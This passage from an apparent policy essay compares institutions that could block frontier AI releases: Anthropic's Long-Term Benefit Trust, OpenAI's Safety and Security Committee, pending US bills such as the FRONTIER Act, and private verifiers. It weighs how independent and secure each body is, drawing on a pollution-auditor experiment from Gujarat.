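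The trust is therefore well protected from investors who want faster growth, but less so from the employees who build the models. Whether that is a weakness depends on how those employees would act. They may notice a dangerous shortcut before anyone else does and side with the trustees. But they also tend to own shares, and when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, the staff took his side.

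The trust's power over a release is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the S-1. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct management. This process might be quick enough for a closed model, since the company can withdraw it later.

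The trustees might also struggle to judge the test results. In October 2026 they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems right. The trustees can probably tell when executives are misleading them, but they would need help judging whether a biology test was too easy.

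A vacancy can leave the trust without a majority on the board. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority at any time by filling the seat.

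According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

When most of the founders have gone and their special share ends, the board is due to divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms ending in different years, as KSL reports. With seven seats in groups of two, two and three, anyone trying to take over the board through elections would need at least two rounds to win a four-seat majority. The trustees who choose most of the directors would still have one-year terms unless that changes too, so, as at the Oversight Board, they would have less secure positions than the people they appoint.

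### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on November 17, 2023. But employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Nobody had to prove cause against them. They gave up their seats because most of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, and the company might have collapsed if the directors had stayed.

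The present committee dates from 2024, and Altman was initially a member. He left in September of that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since then.

The position of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in exchange for their agreement not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The committee stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board but not join it.

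The threshold clause is unusually good because it lets the committee refuse a model even if the company loosens its own safety standard just before the decision.

The committee's members are less protected than its powers would suggest. A board can generally reassign committee seats by majority vote, without giving a reason. When OpenAI made its commitments, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Altman was one of them. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only the Foundation. Even with two such directors, those who sit on both boards could outvote them on who belongs to the committee.

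The Foundation also owned about 26 per cent of the company at the time, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It wants the money for charitable work, which is a better motive than personal gain, but a refused release could still cost it billions. The OpenAI committee that can halt a release therefore belongs to a large shareholder. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, but they can't halt a release themselves.

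OpenAI's promises differ from an ordinary company policy mainly because outsiders can enforce them. Delaware's attorney general is supposed to get notice before significant changes in governance, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can both object if OpenAI breaks its promises. They are elected politicians with their own ambitions, and their offices have few people who can assess a frontier model. But they don't work for the president, and replacing both would take elections in two states. A contract that sets up a release panel could similarly require the developer to tell the attorney general before anyone changes the panel's membership.

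### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government explicit powers over frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which came only seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

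The earlier draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary to oversee evaluations of AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but it would give the director less protection. After *Braidwood*, the secretary could still dismiss the director at will unless the law clearly prohibited it.

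According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July version of the act would also let the secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. If Congress combined that power with the earlier draft's plan for CAISI, the person running the tests would owe her job to the secretary, who would decide what to do about the results. The model would be released unless the secretary acted, so a secretary who wanted it released wouldn't need to overrule her. He could do nothing, or replace her before the tests finished.

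A secretary who wanted to punish a developer would have to act in his own name, which at least makes it clear whom to sue or blame. Supreme Court decisions on officials who use executive power may prevent Congress from giving much stronger protection to a federal regulator that can block releases. Congress could still give CAISI's director a fixed term, require her to publish her findings before the secretary decides, and require the secretary to explain any disagreement in writing. These measures would not prevent her dismissal, but they would make a sudden change in findings easier to see.

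Two other proposals would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Leaving the regulator without officials would therefore hold up releases, and a president who wanted a model released would need officials willing to approve it. The power to appoint them would matter more than under the FRONTIER Act.

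The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Working there daily, they would see things that a panel reading test reports would not. They would also make friends and hear about job openings there, which could weaken their independence. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors at reactors after seven years at one site. Frontier AI has so few sites that evaluators would soon run out of new ones, though they could move every year or two because they would all apply much the same tests.

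Federal bills can also limit what states may do. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the July text would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. That could make it harder for a state to create a panel with both a veto and for-cause protection. According to Transformer, the revised FRONTIER Act and the other two proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

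### Private verifiers

Some people would rather not have a standing panel. In Capitol Releases' collection of reactions to the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms could hire new specialists in weeks and pay salaries closer to a developer's than a government could, and a president couldn't dismiss their staff.

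In such a market, an assessor's security depends on her firm's contract with the developer. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they can appoint, renew and dismiss them, a power no politician has over a release panel. Like the arbitrators in the consumer-finance model, verifiers who competed for that business would have a reason to slant toward developers. Verifiers would also have very few customers. With five frontier developers of equal size, a verifier that worked for all of them would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

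The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises an objection to a framework that relies on private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry. But the Institute also points out that the framework's release requirement would bind labs only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A government that wanted weak reviews could cut CAISI's budget, so moving assessment into government would replace one kind of dependence with dependence on government funding.

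Supporters of verifiers can answer that liability would keep them honest, because a firm that approved a dangerous model would pay for the damage. The Institute thinks the framework's other obligations need liability for severe harms to have consequences, but objects that the framework states this liability only as a principle. The effect of liability is also limited, because a firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm the model causes.

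Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer may be more promising, and there is experimental evidence for this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

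The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions can expose an auditor who lied, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Rechecking an AI review would still catch a verifier who skipped a test or misreported its result. A regulator could collect a fee from every AI developer, assign verifiers by lot, and keep each one in place until its review was finished, so that a developer couldn't switch verifiers after a bad first report.
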